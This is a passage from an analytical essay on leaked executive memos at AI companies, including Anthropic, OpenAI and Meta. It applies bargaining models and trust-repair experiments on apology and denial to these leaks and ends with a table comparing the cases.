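Hegseth's ultimatum looks a little like one of these bills, because he publicly demanded a term that Anthropic had refused for months. The model would explain why the two sides never signed, even though some participants thought they were very close to a deal. But the model assumes that each side knows what the other would accept, which fits this case less well because people close to the talks disagreed about whether Hegseth would have accepted any limit at all.

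A leak can give the audience in this model the information it lacks about the offers. Amodei wrote in his leaked memo that the Pentagon had been ready to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase. If that was true, Anthropic's position was much less extreme than officials had suggested. So the leak may have hurt the company with the Pentagon while helping it with everyone else.

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, modelled the choice between negotiating in public and in private. In the model, constituents do not know how far their representative shares their interests. A representative can prove loyalty in public by taking a hard line, which makes the talks more likely to break down. Compromise is easier in private, but constituents lose a way of checking whose interests the representative served. Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes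 over publicity in parliaments and in a more recent dispute over opening up the EU's Council of Ministers.

The result depends on constituents being unable to tell a sensible compromise from a betrayal, since otherwise negotiators would have no need to posture. A similar problem arises when constituents doubt a negotiator's skill rather than loyalty. Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, show that less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when their constituents are watching, to look more skilled.

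*Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private talks let two governments strike deals at the expense of others. OpenAI's contract is a reasonable parallel, because the gap on commercial data about Americans closed only after outsiders could read the excerpt.

A leak combines some of the disadvantages of private and public negotiation. Negotiators posture because they cannot count on privacy, and the public sees only one side's account, often too late to affect the terms.

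### Apologising and denying

After a leak, the executive has to say something, and the best-known experiments on what to say are in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004). The researchers asked 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses, to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that former colleagues had accused her of filing a false tax return.

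The accusation was either that she had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, or that she had understated a client's income on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

In a second study, 444 students saw the same videos and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives the average ratings from the first study and from the students in the second study who read that she was guilty.

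| Accusation and reply | Integrity, no ruling | Willingness to hire, no ruling | Integrity, found guilty | Willingness to hire, found guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence, apologised | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Competence, denied | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Integrity, apologised | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Integrity, denied | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When there was no ruling, apologising repaired trust better after an accusation of incompetence, and denial did after an accusation of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because most people think a competent person can sometimes perform badly, so admitting a mistake does little damage and a promise to improve is believable. But people tend to think only dishonest people act dishonestly, so a single confession convinces them that the person is dishonest.

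The last two columns are more relevant to leaks, because an authentic document establishes the facts much as the board's ruling did. Once the students knew that the candidate had cheated, denial no longer made her seem more honest, and it made them much less willing to hire her. The overall penalty for lying was still small. On most measures, a guilty candidate who had denied cheating did about as well as one who had confessed, which worried the researchers.

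The studies are limited because the participants were students judging a stranger in a single sitting, while an executive's staff have years of experience to go on. Neither reply fully repaired the damage. In a pilot with 71 other students, willingness to hire fell from 4.84 to 2.00 after the accusation of dishonesty, and the best reply in the first study restored it only to 4.45.

Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern, including for groups of people judging together. In one experiment with 368 participants, an organisation's apology for an ethical failure helped to restore trust because people found it more credible than a refusal to accept blame, but apologising also had a separate effect that reduced trust. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested a third option, neither confirming nor denying, and found that it was a poor answer to an accusation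 of dishonesty. Anthropic responded in a similar way when The Intercept asked about the company's Emirati shareholder.

*Heads will roll!* (Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, looks at how a company can recover after its chief executive does something wrong. The board can make clear that the guilty person is different from the company's other leaders. If the executive has to stay, the board can ask for an apology that admits the wrongdoing, so that people see the executive as reformed. As far as anyone knows, Amodei's apology was his own idea.

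AI executives have mostly responded as this research suggests they should, by admitting mistakes but not bad intent. Altman wrote that the Pentagon deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He admitted to being sloppy, which is a failure of competence, but only to looking opportunistic. He also apologised for not having known that the exit agreements threatened employees' shares, thereby denying that he had intended the threat. Meta called its rules about children "erroneous", and Amodei blamed a difficult day.

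The audience decides which kind of failure it was. In the experiments, both versions described the same incorrect tax return and differed only in the explanation. Altman's account of the exit agreements was less convincing after Vox published documents with his signature on them. Amodei presented his memo as a lapse in tone, but an official who already thought Anthropic was hostile could read it as hostility he had failed to hide.

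### Why institutions put up with some leaks

Institutions punish few leaks, which is odd if leaks do so much harm. The law professor David Pozen studied this pattern in the US government in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013). Presidents of both parties had condemned leaks for decades, yet prosecutors had brought only about a dozen criminal cases over disclosures to the press in nearly a century.

One explanation for why few leakers are punished is that they are hard to catch. Pozen thought that this was only part of the reason, and that senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Officials often plant stories by giving reporters information anonymously with their superiors' approval. If the government punished every real leak, readers would know that any story without a culprit was a plant, and would stop believing it. Many disclosures fall somewhere between leaks and plants,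 because an official may have vague permission to talk to the press that nobody wants to define. Some leaking also makes extensive secrecy easier for the public to accept.

Companies have less need of this, since they can publish what they like and nobody expects them to be open by default, but the logic still applies in part. Altman's memo of 26 February made him look principled when it reached The Wall Street Journal, and a press release with the same words would have carried less weight. A chief executive therefore has mixed feelings about stopping leaks altogether, though that does not mean anyone arranged this one.

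OpenAI's record is consistent with this. Its publicised dismissals, in 2024 and 2026, involved what researchers allegedly did with sensitive information, including sharing it with outside experts. No one is known to have lost a job over the leaks of Altman's remarks about the Pentagon. The company may care more about protecting its technology than about avoiding embarrassment, or it may simply have had no way to identify who leaked from a meeting of thousands.

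### The cases compared

The last column of this table concerns only whether disclosure caused the change, not how important the change was.

| Case | Route | Outside audience that mattered most | Company's response | What changed | Evidence that disclosure caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents in Musk v. OpenAI | Discovery | Jurors, possible investors | Contested Musk's reading in court | OpenAI's public image; the verdict was about timing | Moderate for the image, none for the verdict |
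| Amodei's Pentagon memo | Leak | Pentagon, White House | Apology for the tone | Contract talks stopped that week | Moderate for the talks, none for the designation |
| Altman's Pentagon messages and contract excerpt | Leaks, authorised disclosure | Users, critics of the deal | New contract clauses | Tighter limits on surveillance | Strong for the excerpt, weak for the messages |
| Amodei's memo on Gulf investment | Leak | Press, critics | Statement that left out the investment | How people saw the investment | Strong for the coverage, none for the decision |
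| Brockman's super PAC message | Leak | Politicians | OpenAI had already distanced itself | Little; he had decided months earlier | None |
| OpenAI's messages on rivals, revenue and slowing down | Leaks | Investors | Open discussion of some of them | No measured effect | None |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leak | Former staff | Apologies, then withdrawal | Former staff free to criticise | Strong |
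| Meta's chatbot rules | Leak | Legislators, parents | Called the examples errors | Passage on children removed, teenagers' use limited | Strong |
| Article on OpenAI's Astra model | Suspected leak | Competitors | Internal investigation | Three researchers dismissed | Strong for the investigation, disputed for the dismissals |

Disclosure most clearly changed what a company allowed or promised when the text set rules or terms, such as a contract, an exit agreement or a manual. This roughly fits the theory of cheap talk. A counterpart or critic can discount an executive's opinion in a memo because it cannot be verified. A clause sets terms that anyone can read once it is disclosed, and the company has to defend it or change it.

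The prediction that publicity hardens positions also fits the evidence fairly well. Amodei and Michael made progress even after the public rupture, but they are not known to have made any after the memo appeared. The test is imperfect, because Hegseth had ordered his department to insist on "all lawful uses" in January, before the dispute was in the news.

Audience costs are harder to detect. Anthropic kept to its red lines after the leak, as Fearon's model predicts, but it had also kept to them before, when nobody outside knew about them. Amodei's promise to "hold firm" with Gulf investors should be a better test, since staff and the public can both quote it back to him, but no investor is known to have challenged it.

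Amodei's reply matched the research advice on apologies, but nobody surveyed Anthropic's staff or the Pentagon's negotiators before and after he apologised, so its effect is unknown.

One good example supports the idea that executives will write less frankly as leaks become more likely. Altman's published message was noticeably blander than what he told staff in a meeting the next day. A proper test would compare a company's memos from before and after a damaging leak, but outsiders have only the ones that leaked.

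Amodei's Pentagon memo is hard to explain by the calculation about readers, since that calculation weighed against sending it. He may have thought that his staff would stay discreet, or that keeping their trust that night mattered more than almost any consequence of a leak. But he wrote the memo within hours of the President's order, and he quite likely didn't weigh the risk at all.
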